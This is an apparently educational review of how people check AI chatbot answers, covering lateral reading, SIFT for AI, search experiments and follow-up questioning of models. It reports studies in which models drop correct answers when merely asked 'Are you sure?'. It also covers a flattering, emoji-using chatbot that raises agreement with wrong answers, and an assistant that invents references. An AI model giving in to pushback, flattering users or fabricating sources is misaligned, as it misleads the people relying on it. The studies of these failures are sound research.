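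When the answer names a source, tracing a claim means checking that source. In *Traditional Information Literacy Instruction Prepares Students to Evaluate AI Texts*, Laflen (2026) asked Google's Gemini for a paper that used real sources to argue that buildings should no longer have stairs. Two of its three references did not exist as cited. The third was a real World Health Organization report on disability, but it doesn't advocate getting rid of stairs.

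The page an AI tool links to may itself rely on another source. Caulfield's *SIFT for AI* describes a class exercise on a claim that chocolate improves memory. The AI tool linked to a news site, which linked to the study. The study's highlights mentioned flavanols, compounds found in cocoa, but not chocolate. A user who stopped at the news site would have confirmed that somebody had made the claim, without learning what the researchers tested.

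When an AI answer names no source, the user has to search for one. The University of Calgary's *Evaluating AI outputs* recommends being wary of claims that seem to have no source. But failing to find a source is only weak evidence of fabrication, because it may be behind a paywall or the user may have searched poorly.

### One answer, from claim to origin

Suppose the tenant from the earlier example receives a fuller answer about the deposit. It contains four separate claims.

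| Claim in the answer | If it is wrong |
|---|---|
| The landlord has 60 days to return the deposit | The tenant waits a month too long |
| The city housing office's tenant guide gives this limit | The deadline loses its support |
| The landlord can't charge for ordinary wear | The tenant disputes a lawful deduction |
| A friendly reminder is the best first step | The tenant loses a few days |

The last of these is advice, which no reference work can settle. A librarian's column in the Kansas Press Association's *How to know if you can trust an artificial intelligence chatbot’s answer* (2026) similarly notes that a source can often settle a factual claim, but well-reasoned guidance can still be wrong for the person who receives it. The deadline matters most of the three factual claims because the tenant is about to act on it.

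The tenant searches for the city's name and "deposit return deadline". Leaving out "60 days" avoids favouring pages that happen to contain that number. The results begin with an AI summary, a law firm's advertisement and an article about another state. The tenant skips all three, opens the housing office's guide in a new tab and uses the find function to look for "days". The guide gives a limit of 30 days and cites a section of the city code.

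The tenant has caught the error and could stop here. Following the reference to the rule itself takes another minute. Reading the whole section, not just the sentence with the number, turns up the condition about the forwarding address.

Some false claims answer questions that have no known answer. Wineburg and Ziv describe a chatbot's account of the Battle of Lexington, which opened the American Revolution. It put British deaths at "two or three", but a reference work would show there were none. It also said an unknown British soldier fired the first shot, but nobody knows which side fired first. A user who searches for the soldier's name will find nothing and may conclude only that it wasn't recorded. Searching for "who fired first at Lexington" doesn't assume the shooter was British.

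### Where the methods' authors now disagree

Wineburg's former research group at Stanford, now the Digital Inquiry Group, still centres its teaching on lateral reading. In its school lesson *AI Chatbot Claims*, students learn how chatbots produce information and then use lateral reading to investigate a chatbot's claims. Breakstone says in his slides that there is no "free floating information" and asks who is behind the information. Wineburg and Ziv want students to leave the chatbot and search the wider web. They recommend Wikipedia, which requires verifiable sources and has Talk pages that show how editors argued over the evidence.

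Caulfield once held much the same view. He and Wineburg added a postscript on AI to their book *Verified* just after ChatGPT's release, and according to a blog at Oregon State University, they were confident that lateral reading and SIFT would still work. For the next two years, when teachers asked what SIFT for AI looked like, he told them it was the same SIFT. He began to change his mind after a conference in October 2024.

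In March 2026 he published a draft revision. Caulfield, in *A SIFT Rebuild (in progress)*, argues that the account which passes on a claim is now seldom worth investigating, because social media platforms demote links and reward people who repackage other people's reporting. He compares investigating such accounts to questioning the mailman about the contents of a letter. The draft therefore always starts with the claim:

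1. Stop, and put the claim into the assistant in the quickest way.
2. Investigate the evidence by asking follow-up questions.
3. Find better sources by asking for the kind that suits the task.
4. Track it down by opening the sources and seeing whether the assistant has presented them accurately.

Caulfield, in *What does "Investigate the evidence" mean in the SIFT for AI proposal*, demonstrates the second step with a post blaming a large company for the decline of bowling leagues. He pasted the post into Google's AI Mode, ignored the first response and asked for the evidence for and against. The new answer included the claim that one busy Saturday of casual bowling could bring in about $60,000, more than a league brings in over a 36-week season. Caulfield thinks a reader who is only curious can stop there. Someone who plans to share the claim, or has something at stake, should trace the $60,000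 figure to its source, especially because many of the citations were to Reddit.

In *Look before you leap*, Caulfield also has the user do part of click restraint through the assistant. His example is whether vitamin K helps eczema. Before opening anything, the user asks for links to medical associations and eczema experts, and can ask whether a particular journal is respected. This should make people less likely to land on a skin-cream seller's blog and mistake it for medical advice. But this user relies on the assistant's description of its own sources, while the fact-checkers in 2017 judged results by reading the addresses and snippets themselves.

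Wineburg and Ziv would have users leave the chatbot for outside sources straight away. Caulfield would have them ask it one or two more questions first, and would let them stop there when the stakes are low. Those follow-up questions are a same-model check, because even if the assistant searches again, the same system selects and summarises what it finds.

Caulfield bases his support for follow-ups on more than a thousand tests of AI Mode, scored by an automated grader he built, in which almost any neutral follow-up improved the answer. The wording seems to matter, because "Are you sure?" was a bad follow-up in what he called a very minimal test, reported in *The End(s) of Argument* (2025). Willison (2025), in *Is the LLM response wrong, or have you just failed to iterate*, describes one of Caulfield's successes, in which a request for evidence on both sides led AI Mode to conclude that a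 misleading photo was fake. These results measure the quality of answers, not whether people using the routine catch more fabrications. Caulfield writes that he lacks the resources to test the draft, and he discloses that it builds partly on work Google funded in 2025.

The tenant does better to leave the AI answer at once, because one official page settles the deadline and a second AI answer adds little. Caulfield's approach makes more sense for the bowling question, because no single page can settle it and asking for evidence on both sides helps the user find which claims are worth tracing.

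A science educator commented on Caulfield's draft that scientific evidence is often too complex for students to judge, so looking at the source first gave them a place to start. Caulfield replied that users can take the middle steps in any order. In the chocolate exercise, for instance, he had asked whether the industry funded the study, and the assistant found the paper's conflict-of-interest statement and answered no. That is a sensible question for a novice, and the statement is easy to read in the original paper.

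### Whether existing teaching is enough

How well lessons in evaluating sources prepare students for AI depends on what the lessons teach, though some educators think students who have had them are already prepared. Many courses teach students to look for a named author, citations and a scholarly style, sometimes with a checklist. Wineburg and McGrew had already objected that such checklists, some with as many as 30 questions, focus on the features that are easiest to fake. Laflen, whose title states the view she argues against, extends the objection to AI. Gemini's paper on stairs had a clear thesis, orderly paragraphs and references to well-known organisations. Only the shortened references gave it away, and close reading could not have shown whether the sources existed.

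The case is stronger for students who have learned lateral reading, which is Laflen's remedy. Students in Laflen's technical writing course asked ChatGPT to define terms about electronic waste, then compared each definition with three to five others online. Most of the definitions were accurate, but a few students found errors. "End of use" means the point at which an owner stops using a device, but one student found that ChatGPT's definition fitted "end of life" better. She had known neither term beforehand, so she caught the error through the comparison. Laflen doesn't report how many errors the class missed, or how students without the method would have done.

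These students had an advantage most users lack, because the assignment had already narrowed the answer to one definition for them to check. Students who have learned to start by asking who runs a website can use the same search skills on AI answers. But when an answer has no author and contains eight claims, they also need to be taught where to start, which means learning to divide the answer and choose what to check.

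## Experiments on checking AI answers by web search

Wineburg and McGrew's fact-checkers searched well because checking was their job. Most people who doubt an AI answer type a few words into a search engine and look at what comes up. In one experiment, this helped people tell sound AI answers from fabricated ones. In another, people who opened more web pages were no more accurate. In a series of experiments on news articles, searching made people more likely to believe false stories. Much of the difference between these findings comes from what the search results contained.

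### Reading without checking

*Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people notice errors when they only read or listen to answers. In two experiments, 1,222 people rated the credibility of short answers to general-knowledge questions. Half the answers contained factual errors or contradictions, such as advice to make loud noises on meeting a wolf to avoid being noticed. The same information was presented as a Wikipedia entry, as a ChatGPT reply that appeared on screen as if being typed, or in the voice of Amazon's Alexa.

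People found the accurate answers more credible than the flawed ones, but the gap was smaller with Alexa than with the encyclopedia in both experiments. The ChatGPT format narrowed the gap significantly only in the second experiment, so the evidence that conversational formats make flaws harder to spot is weaker for typed chat than for voice. Participants named online encyclopedias as the most trustworthy source but still gave more credence to individual answers from the conversational formats, so general distrust gave them little protection.

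Participants watched recordings of a 2023 version of ChatGPT rather than asking an assistant their own questions. Few tried to check the answers; 44 of the 600 participants in the first experiment admitted looking something up, and the researchers excluded them from the results.

In *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* (Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero, 2026), 405 people rated two true and two false health claims from 1 to 5. One of the false claims was that 80% of people with high blood pressure need no medication. Each group saw the claims as an online article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post. True claims averaged between 3.1 and 3.2 in every format. False claims averaged 2.17 as an article, 2.56 as a ChatGPT conversation and 2.83 as a forum post. Frequent chatbot users rated the ChatGPT versions about the same as other people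 did.

The forum posts did more harm than the ChatGPT conversations, so the AI label is probably not the cause. The conversational style may be the cause, but the forum posts also carried a username that hinted at medical expertise. Two false claims are also a small basis for generalising. Still, both studies suggest that people start at a slight disadvantage when they read a chatbot's answer rather than the same words on an ordinary page.

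### When the web has the answer

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me if You Search*, compared checking AI answers by web search with only reading them. They used 54 questions, such as what happens if you swallow gum, from a test of common misconceptions. Language models of the time wrote a genuine answer to each question, one with a small but important error, and one with a glaring error. Each of 560 people then rated the accuracy of nine answers, three of each kind.

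One group saw only the answers. A second also saw the top three Google results for each question. People in a third group got a search bar with a query already typed in, which they could change before opening the results themselves.

| Average accuracy rating (1 to 5) | No search | Results shown | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine answer | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Minor fabrication | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
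| Major fabrication | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |
| Gap between genuine and minor | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Gap between genuine and major | 0.97 | 1.34 | 1.53 |

Search results helped people tell fabrications from genuine answers, because they lowered ratings of fabrications without making people doubt genuine answers. Ready-made results and people's own searches lowered ratings of fabrications equally well. Only people who searched for themselves rated genuine answers higher than the group without search did, and they were also more confident in those ratings. Nahar and colleagues suspect that people discount evidence when an AI system supplies it in support of its own answer.

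The gain was modest. Even after searching, people rated minor fabrications 3.4 on average, closer to "completely accurate" than to "completely inaccurate". A small error in an otherwise sound answer is hard to notice even when the correction is on the screen.

Searching was also easier than it is at home. About 91% of the sets of results included at least one correct answer, and people left 97% of the ready-made queries unchanged, so they rarely had to think of a good query. The researchers recorded what was on the results page but not whether anyone opened a link. About half of the results contained an AI-generated response, so some of the benefit may have come from a second AI answer. However, a third of the screenshots that people had to upload were missing or unusable. If some of those people never searched, the experiment understates how much searching helps.

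Companies may have little reason to encourage such checks, because both groups with search results rated the assistant lower overall than the group without them, about 3.3 versus 3.55 out of 5.

### When the web disagrees

A 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, summarised in *The Decision to Verify*, let people answering medical questions decide whether to consult outside sources, as users do in real life. Participants who saw an AI system's answers checked less and did worse than those without AI. Searching the web reduced blind agreement with the AI and was associated with better answers, but not enough to close the gap. The result doesn't show that a current assistant would leave people worse off, because the experiment used an earlier generation of AI and such comparisons depend heavily on how often the AI is wrong. The experiment also relied on participants' own reports of whether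 they had checked.

For *The Decision to Verify*, Mert Yazan, Frederik Situmeang and Suzan Verberne used a browser extension to log the pages that 199 participants visited while each answered six multiple-choice questions. A chatbot based on GPT-4.1 had already answered each question on the screen, with links to its sources. Three of its answers were right and three were wrong. Participants could question the chatbot further, press a button that opened Google results for the question, or go to any other site. They earned £0.10 for each question they answered correctly.

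Checking was mostly a matter of habit. For every one of the six questions, 82 people opened at least one page that was not an AI tool, while 63 people never opened one. Only 54 checked some answers and not others. Yet when asked how they had decided whom to believe, 115 people wrote that they checked under certain conditions, often when an answer sounded wrong. In the logs, however, people were no more likely to open a page when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right.

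Hardly anyone checked the chatbot's sources. Its links accounted for about 1% of the non-AI pages that people opened, so the experiment is almost entirely a test of independent search.

People who opened more non-AI pages were no more accurate, although consulting other AI tools did predict accuracy. The same person was also no more accurate on questions where they opened more pages than usual. The researchers didn't randomise who searched, and habitual searchers may differ from other people in many ways. Comparing each person with themselves avoids that problem, but it is still inconclusive because people probably open more pages when they find a question hard, which would make searching look less useful than it is.

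Three details of the analysis could also hide a benefit:

- The page count appears to include the results page that the search button opened. In at least half of all cases people opened one non-AI page or none, so many of these checks may have been a glance at a list of links.
- The statistical model holds constant how hard people thought the question was for the chatbot, and they gave that rating after searching. If a search revealed an error and so raised the rating, the model would credit the rating and not the search.
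- The estimate is imprecise. When the chatbot was wrong, opening about three more pages multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.08, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.4. A useful improvement would fit within that range, as would some harm.

The choice of questions probably matters most. The researchers picked questions on which sources conflict, and they used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. One question asked which South American country has the most plant diversity after Brazil. The right answer was Colombia, but the chatbot answered Venezuela, which Wikipedia's list of the most biodiverse countries also put ahead of Colombia. Participants most often said they looked for agreement between sources, and on this question they could easily find agreement on the wrong country.

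This makes the experiment a hard but realistic test of searching. The researchers had planned to use questions that earlier chatbots got wrong, but newer ones answered most of them correctly. The newer chatbots still made mistakes when sources conflicted or when they missed details of wording. If that holds generally, the errors that remain as assistants improve will include many that a quick search is unlikely to expose.

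### Who resisted the wrong answers

The next table shows how much each factor multiplied the odds that a participant in this experiment chose the right answer. A figure of 1.5 would raise a 50% chance to 60%. Except for the warm chatbot, each figure is for a difference of one standard deviation, roughly the gap between an average person and someone clearly above average.

| | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
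|---|---|---|
| More trust in chatbots | 1.7* | 0.7* |
| More familiar with the topic | 1.4* | 0.6* |
| More chatbot literacy | 0.9 | 1.5* |
| Warm chatbot instead of neutral | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| More non-AI pages opened | 0.9 | 1.1 |

*Statistically significant

Trusting the chatbot helped people when it was right and hurt them when it was wrong, and the effects cancelled out over all six questions. Feeling familiar with the topic had the same effects. People rated their own familiarity, mostly as very low, so a vague sense of having heard of something, rather than actual knowledge, seems to have made wrong answers easier to accept.

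People who trusted the chatbot more also opened fewer outside pages and asked it more questions. The researchers treat trust as an attitude people had from the start, but they measured it at the end. Someone who had just caught the chatbot in several errors would presumably report less trust, so the link may exist partly because checking lowered trust.

Chatbot literacy came closest to helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. It was measured by asking people to rate how well they knew seven terms, such as "token" and "hallucination". Those who scored higher were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong and not significantly less accurate when it was right. They didn't check more often, so they may have been better at judging what they found. The result doesn't show that teaching people these terms would make them more accurate.

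The warm chatbot opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. It doubled the odds that people agreed with a wrong answer. It also raised agreement with right answers by almost as much, though that increase fell just short of statistical significance. Warmth therefore seems to make people more likely to agree with an answer, whether it is right or wrong. It had no significant effect on whether they opened other pages, and only seven people mentioned it when explaining their decisions.

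### When a search confirms the falsehood

The best-known evidence against searching concerns news articles. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, ran five experiments between 2019 and 2021. Each day they selected popular articles from mainstream and low-quality sites, and in most of the experiments participants judged them within three days of publication. Professional fact-checkers also rated each article, and their most common verdict determined whether it counted as true or false.

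In the first experiment, people asked to search were 5.7 percentage points more likely to believe a false article than people who only read it (about 36% versus 30%). Searching raised belief in false articles in all five experiments. But it also raised belief in true articles, so its effect on people's ability to tell true from false is less clear. The last column subtracts the rise for false articles from the rise for true ones.

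| Experiment | Comparison | False articles believed | True articles believed | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searchers and non-searchers | +5.7 | +7.2 | +1.5 |
| 2 | Same people before and after searching | +7.1 | +2.1 | −5.0 |
| 3 | As 2, three to six months after publication | +6.6 | +4.7 | −1.9 |
| 4 | As 2, articles on COVID-19 | +6.7 | +3.0 | −3.7 |
| 5 | Searchers and non-searchers, with browser logs | +10.7 | +15 | +4.3 |

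In experiments that compared people who searched with a separate group who didn't, the searchers were more likely to believe both true and false articles and, if anything, slightly better at telling them apart. In three experiments where people rated an article, searched, and rated it again, they became worse at telling true from false. Those three had no group that re-rated the articles without searching, so some of the change may come from being asked twice. In the second experiment, 17.6% of people who had correctly called an article false changed their verdict to true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called one true changed it to false.

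Aslett and colleagues explain this with data voids, which are topics or phrases that reliable sources have written little about, leaving unreliable ones to fill the search results. One false article had a headline warning of an "engineered famine" in the United States. None of the searches for "famine" without the word "engineered" returned an unreliable news site, but 63% of those that included both words did. The phrase came from the article, and reliable news sites had no reason to use it.

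More generally, 77% of searches that pasted in a false article's headline or address returned at least one unreliable source, compared with 21% of other searches. Some of those sources were the article itself, but with it excluded the figures were still 57% and 18%. People with lower digital literacy were more likely to paste in the headline or address. Pasting can't be the whole explanation, though, because it made up only about 9% of searches. On these figures, about three-quarters of the searches that returned an unreliable source didn't involve pasting.

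People who saw unreliable search results were more likely to believe the false article, as the theory predicts. But people who saw only highly reliable sites believed false articles about as often as people who had not searched. This may be because reliable reports often confirm the background to a story without addressing the false part. For example, articles about food shortages would make a famine sound plausible without showing whether anyone had engineered it.

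The harm may be less general than the title suggests. The fact-checkers often disagreed with one another, and the effect was weaker for the articles they most agreed were false. In the fifth experiment, 62% of the people in the search group dropped out, compared with 20% of the others, partly because of the software that recorded their results. The instructions also told people to use the most relevant evidence from any source if they couldn't find evidence from one they trusted, but a further experiment with different wording found similar effects, so the instructions are less likely to be the cause.

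Unlike false news stories, which low-quality sites tend to copy from one another, a reference that an assistant has just invented usually has no copies online, so a search for it finds no false support. The data-void problem is more relevant when the assistant took its error from the web, as with Google's bees, because the user may find the same page and take it for confirmation.

### Replies to the finding

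Other studies of searching have had mixed results. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated misleading videos less credible after searching, and their average rating of the content fell from 2.2 to 1.9. They had doubted the videos from the start, which may have led them to look for rebuttals. In *Online search is more likely to lead students to validate true news* (2023), participants judged six news items before and after searching. Searching did more to confirm true items than to refute false ones. Nahar and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Tu in which people who looked up related information judged headlines more accurately than people who did not.

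In *Query Smarter, Trust Better?*, Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed 765 queries about false articles from Aslett's fifth experiment and argue that how people search matters more than whether they search. People who ended up rejecting the article had made more queries than those who ended up believing it, 1.82 on average compared with 1.53. Their results came from slightly more reliable sites, and their queries shared fewer words with the headline. They also moved further from the headline's wording with each new query, while those who ended up believing the article kept using its words.

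This fits the data-void explanation, but it compares searchers only with other searchers, so it can't show that good searchers did better than they would have done by just reading. People who already suspected an article may also have searched longer and chosen more sceptical words. Elsweiler and colleagues cite earlier research that gives stronger evidence that search results matter. In that research, people were less likely to answer correctly when results were biased towards a wrong answer, and more likely to when results were biased towards the right one.

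The finding is not an argument against lateral reading, which Aslett recommends in the University of Central Florida article *Doing Your Own Online Fact-checking May Not Be as Effective*. People in the experiments were told to search for evidence but were not trained to judge who had published it.

### Which ways of searching help

Elsweiler and colleagues tested search tips based on their analysis. Each of 200 people used a search engine to judge one false news article, and four of the five groups saw a tip on the screen.

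| Tip | Recognised the article as false | Queries per person | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0% | 1.27 | 5 min 37 s |
| Read the article's first paragraph before searching | 57.1% | 1.47 | 5 min 32 s |
| Use your own words | 55.1% | 1.37 | 5 min 23 s |
| Make several queries | 51.3% | 1.42 | 6 min |
| Read all the search results before writing a query | 77.8% | 1.47 | 6 min 40 s |

The tips didn't significantly improve the reliability of the search results, the outcome the researchers had planned to test. The advice to read all the results looks promising and took people about a minute longer. But with only about 40 people in each group, one of four tips could easily look this good by chance. The trial is also weak evidence on whether making several queries works, because people given that tip made hardly more queries than people given no tip. It mainly shows that a line of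 advice on the screen doesn't change how people search. Similarly, when chatbots coach people to reason about a claim, users often press for the answer anyway, according to Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero.

When Elsweiler and colleagues had a language model write queries about the false articles, the reliability of the results tended to rise from the first position to the tenth. This also supports the fact-checkers' click restraint, the habit of looking down the page before clicking.

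None of these experiments timed individual searches. The times in the table cover the whole task, including reading the article and answering a questionnaire. The median session in *Catch Me if You Search* lasted 12 minutes 52 seconds for nine answers, or about 86 seconds each, but this includes people who didn't search. In *The Decision to Verify*, participants took about 20 minutes on average for six questions, a tutorial and several questionnaires, or 3 minutes 20 seconds per question. A quick search therefore probably takes a minute or two, and checking an unfamiliar news story takes longer.

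The best-supported way to search is to use the question rather than the AI's answer. The ready-made searches that helped people detect fabrications started from a question, while the searches most likely to return unreliable sites repeated phrases from a false article. No experiment has randomly assigned people to use one wording or the other when checking AI answers, so this advice rests on a comparison between studies. Following it takes no extra effort; the tenant in the earlier example did so by leaving the 60 days out of the query.

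If several independent sources agree, the tenant can compare their figure with the assistant's and stop. If the results conflict, opening more pages until one supports the assistant is a poor strategy, because nearly every conflicting question in *The Decision to Verify* had such a page. Reading the wording closely resolved those questions. French Guiana has more forest per person than Suriname, but the question asked for a country, and French Guiana is a French territory. Mosquitoes cause more deaths than any tiger, but the question asked about a single man-eating animal. If one page gives the tenant 30 days and another gives 60, it helps to find out which city and what kind of tenancy each page describes.

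## Experiments on checking an AI answer with AI

Many people who doubt an AI answer check it by asking an AI. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), 46% of students' comments on how they spot fabrications described some form of checking, and 30% of those involved going back to the same assistant to repeat the question or ask for more detail, a source or a confidence level. Other people put the question to a second assistant. Either check can take only seconds, which is faster than a web search, but it is useful only if wrong answers change more often than right ones.

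### Challenging the same assistant

Early chatbots often changed their answers when challenged. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) describes an experiment by Laban and colleagues, first published in 2023, in which models reversed about 46% of their answers when asked "are you sure?". Accuracy fell by 17% on average.

*Certainty robustness* (Saadat and Nemzer, 2026) tested four models from 2025 on 200 maths and reasoning questions. It followed each answer with either "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!", without giving evidence. The table shows how often each challenge overturned a right answer and how often it fixed a wrong one.

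| Model | "Are you sure?": right answers lost | "Are you sure?": wrong answers fixed | "You are wrong!": right answers lost | "You are wrong!": wrong answers fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 9% | 23% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 14% | 71% | 16% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 23% | 8% | 35% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8% | 9% | 19% | 14% |

Asking GPT-5.2 "Are you sure?" led it to abandon 72 right answers and correct six wrong ones. Claude kept most of its right answers when asked the same question but abandoned most of them when told it was wrong. Users can't know which wording will make their assistant drop a right answer, so they can't infer much from a changed answer.

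*Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) gives a rule for when challenging a model's answers improves accuracy. If a share *a* of the answers are right, and a challenge fixes a share *c* of the wrong ones and overturns a share *k* of the right ones, accuracy changes by (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*. The challenge helps only if *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*). On Saadat and Nemzer's figures, asking "Are you sure?" helps GPT-5.2 only if fewer than 14% of its answers are right, and Gemini 3 Pro only if fewer than 95% are.

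The rule is hard to satisfy because everyday answers are mostly right. If 5.8% of responses contain a major error, as in OpenAI's test of GPT-5.2, a challenge must fix wrong answers at more than 16 times the rate at which it overturns right ones. Only Gemini 3 Pro after "Are you sure?" meets that standard, and its figure depends on only two right answers that it overturned. But the rule assumes that the user adopts the second answer. Someone who treats a changed answer only as a reason to look elsewhere loses a few minutes when the first answer was right.

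The length of the reply matters too. Lee tested four small open models on multiple-choice questions. When one of them, Qwen3-4B, was limited to 96 tokens (words or parts of words) in its reply to the challenge, it corrected 12% of its wrong answers and changed 8% of its right answers to wrong ones. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, those figures rose to 43% and 14%. Asking an assistant to work through the problem again is therefore probably better than asking for a yes or no.

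Other small models did much worse. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) found that pushback led models to abandon about 42% of their right answers and correct about 13% of their wrong ones.

An AI's apology doesn't show that its first answer was wrong. OLMo-2 7B, one of Lee's models, opened 80% of its replies by conceding to the user but gave up only 20% of its right answers. A reply that shows new working is a better guide to the right answer. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) challenged commercial models on arithmetic problems. For most challenges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out new calculations in 70% to 91% of its replies, and the great majority of those replies ended with the right answer. When a user stated the opposite answer fairly confidently, Claude Haiku 4.5 switched in 98% of the replies that showed no working, and it gave up right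 answers more readily than wrong ones.

The newest models seem steadier when challenged, though the evidence comes from a slightly different task. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) gave models a student's correct solution to an engineering problem and a message from the student saying it was wrong. Gemini 4 Argon confirmed the correct work 98.5% of the time, GPT-6 Astra 96.5% and Claude Fable 5.1 92.5%. The weakest model, GLM-5.3-Flash, did so 46.5% of the time. Because the models were assessing someone else's correct work, the results don't measure how often a challenge would lead them to correct their own mistakes.

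### Why facts are harder to recheck than sums

A model can rework a calculation, but it can't work out a fact such as how long a landlord has to return a deposit. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, asked small open models trivia questions and collected 81 errors that one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, had repeated when asked again. Further repetition fixed two of these errors, and asking in a fresh chat fixed none. Supplying the correct answer fixed 75% to 95%, depending on the wording, but that doesn't help a user who doesn't know the correct answer.

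Tran asked the models for brief replies, which may explain part of the gap between these results and Lee's. Larger models with time to reason might do better. In two follow-up tests on four models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, repair rates stayed below 15% when the models were not given an answer.

Naming a wrong answer also led the AI to change many right answers. It may therefore agree with a tenant who asks "isn't it 45 days?" whether or not that is correct. Repeating the original question is safer than suggesting a number.

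Letting the model abstain was more informative. In Tran's test, it abstained on 94% of the questions it had twice got wrong, but also on 62% of those it had twice got right. A user who rejected an answer whenever the model abstained would have a discernment of 0.32. The option flags many errors but also many correct answers, and it doesn't provide the missing fact.

Some evidence comes from people as well as models. In *The Decision to Verify*, participants who sent the chatbot more messages were more accurate overall (*p* = .006). When the chatbot's first answer was wrong, participants who sent one standard deviation more messages had about 25% higher odds of choosing correctly, but this difference could be due to chance (*p* = .112). The chatbot could search the web, so a follow-up question might have produced new evidence as well as a second opinion from the same model.

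### Asking for a source or a confidence level

Asking an AI for a source doesn't confirm its answer, because the AI that gave the 60-day limit can also invent a plausible tenant guide to support it. The request still helps by giving the tenant something to look up. If the guide doesn't exist, the claim is unsupported, but the tenant still doesn't know the true limit. No published experiment appears to have measured how often asking for a source exposes a fabrication.

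Stated confidence is easier to measure but easy to misread. Saadat and Nemzer asked each model to rate its confidence from 1 to 100, then added the rating to the model's score if the answer was right and subtracted it if the answer was wrong. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, at 13,795. But a model with Gemini's accuracy would score 13,800 by giving a rating of 100 every time, so the score doesn't show that a user could spot Gemini's errors from its ratings.

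GPT-5.2 scored 8,543, compared with the 6,600 it would have scored by always claiming certainty, and Claude scored 7,876, compared with 6,200. Both models must have given lower confidence ratings to at least some of their wrong answers. Even so, a high rating from GPT-5.2 would be a poor reason to accept an answer, because the model often drops its answers when asked whether it is sure.

### Asking again in a fresh chat

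A new conversation doesn't include the first answer, so the model can't simply copy it. Assistants usually choose their words with some randomness, but separate attempts tend to agree on a fact that the training text strongly supports. Details such as names, dates and numbers tend to vary when the model is making them up.

Researchers built several error detectors on this principle in the early 2020s. SelfCheckGPT, from 2023, generated several further answers to a prompt and flagged sentences in the first that the others didn't support. Semantic entropy, from the same period, groups answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. If a share *pᵢ* of the answers falls into group *i*, the entropy is

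*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

Suppose the tenant asks the same question in five new chats and gets 60 days, 45 days, two months, 30 days and 60 days. "Two months" means roughly the same as 60 days, so the answers form three groups, one with three answers and two with one each. The entropy is −(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 2 × 0.2 log₂ 0.2), or about 1.37. It would be zero if all five answers agreed and 2.32 if all five differed. A user can see the disagreement without calculating the entropy. The disagreement shows that the deadline is uncertain but not which answer is right, and in this example the most common answer is wrong.

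Suppose the model learned the 60-day limit from an outdated guide that many websites copied. All five chats give 60 days, so the entropy is zero. The method detects differences between answers, so it can't detect an error that the model makes every time.

Most errors probably fall between these extremes. If an assistant gives the same wrong answer in 70% of chats, asking again once will miss the error 70% of the time, and asking again four times will miss it 24% of the time. Repetition also causes false alarms. If the assistant gives the right answer in 95% of chats, at least one of four repeats will differ from a correct first answer 19% of the time.

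AI models repeat some errors very consistently. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) examined 46 difficult science questions. On those that both GPT-4.1 and the Claude models got wrong, GPT-4.1's consistency averaged about 0.85 out of 1. The sample is small and the analysis is exploratory, but the result agrees with Tran's finding that some errors persist in a fresh chat. Repeating a question is therefore best suited to catching invented details, and a stable answer is weak evidence that something is true.

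### How often a second model makes the same mistake

A second company's assistant may repeat the first one's error despite its separate training, because developers draw on much of the same public text, and a misconception that is common there can end up in every model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), the largest comparison, covered 349 models on one set of tests and 71 on another, and found that pairs of models often chose the same wrong answer. More accurate models had more errors in common. Some pairs from different companies made almost identical mistakes. A Google model and a Writer model gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

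Newer models still share errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was less accurate than the best single model, at 84.3% versus 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but a user who doesn't know the law can't tell which one.

Agreement and disagreement between two assistants have different value as evidence. Suppose the first assistant is wrong on 60 of 1,000 questions, and the second repeats half of those errors and gives a different answer on 5% of the questions the first got right.

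| | First assistant right | First assistant wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second agrees | 893 | 30 | 3.3% |
| Second disagrees | 47 | 30 | 39% |

Agreement from the second assistant lowers the chance of an error only from 6% to 3.3%, while disagreement raises it to 39%. The second assistant is therefore more useful for flagging possible errors than for confirming answers. If it repeated 87% of the errors, agreement would lower the chance only to about 5.5%.

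Multiple-choice tests probably overstate how often models share some kinds of fabrication. When a question has only a few wrong options and one of them is tempting, models easily choose the same one. An invented journal article can have any combination of author, title and year, so two assistants are unlikely to invent the same one independently. A second model should therefore be better at exposing an invented reference than a widespread misconception or an outdated rule. None of these studies tested that difference directly.

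The second assistant should also not see the first one's answer. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) tested models on probability exercises that came with a wrong solution from another model. Performance fell by 34% on average, compared with 11% and 7% for two other kinds of misleading suggestion. Each wrong solution came from the strongest model that had failed the exercise, so it was probably more persuasive than an average mistake. But pasting in an answer and asking "is this right?" creates the same risk. Asking the original question again takes no longer and keeps the second answer more independent.

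### Do people who consult other AI tools catch more errors?

*The Decision to Verify* is the main evidence that consulting a second AI helps. Participants who opened more pages from other chatbots and AI search summaries answered its six questions more accurately (*p* = .008). The researchers concluded that checking with other AI tools can be an alternative to web search.

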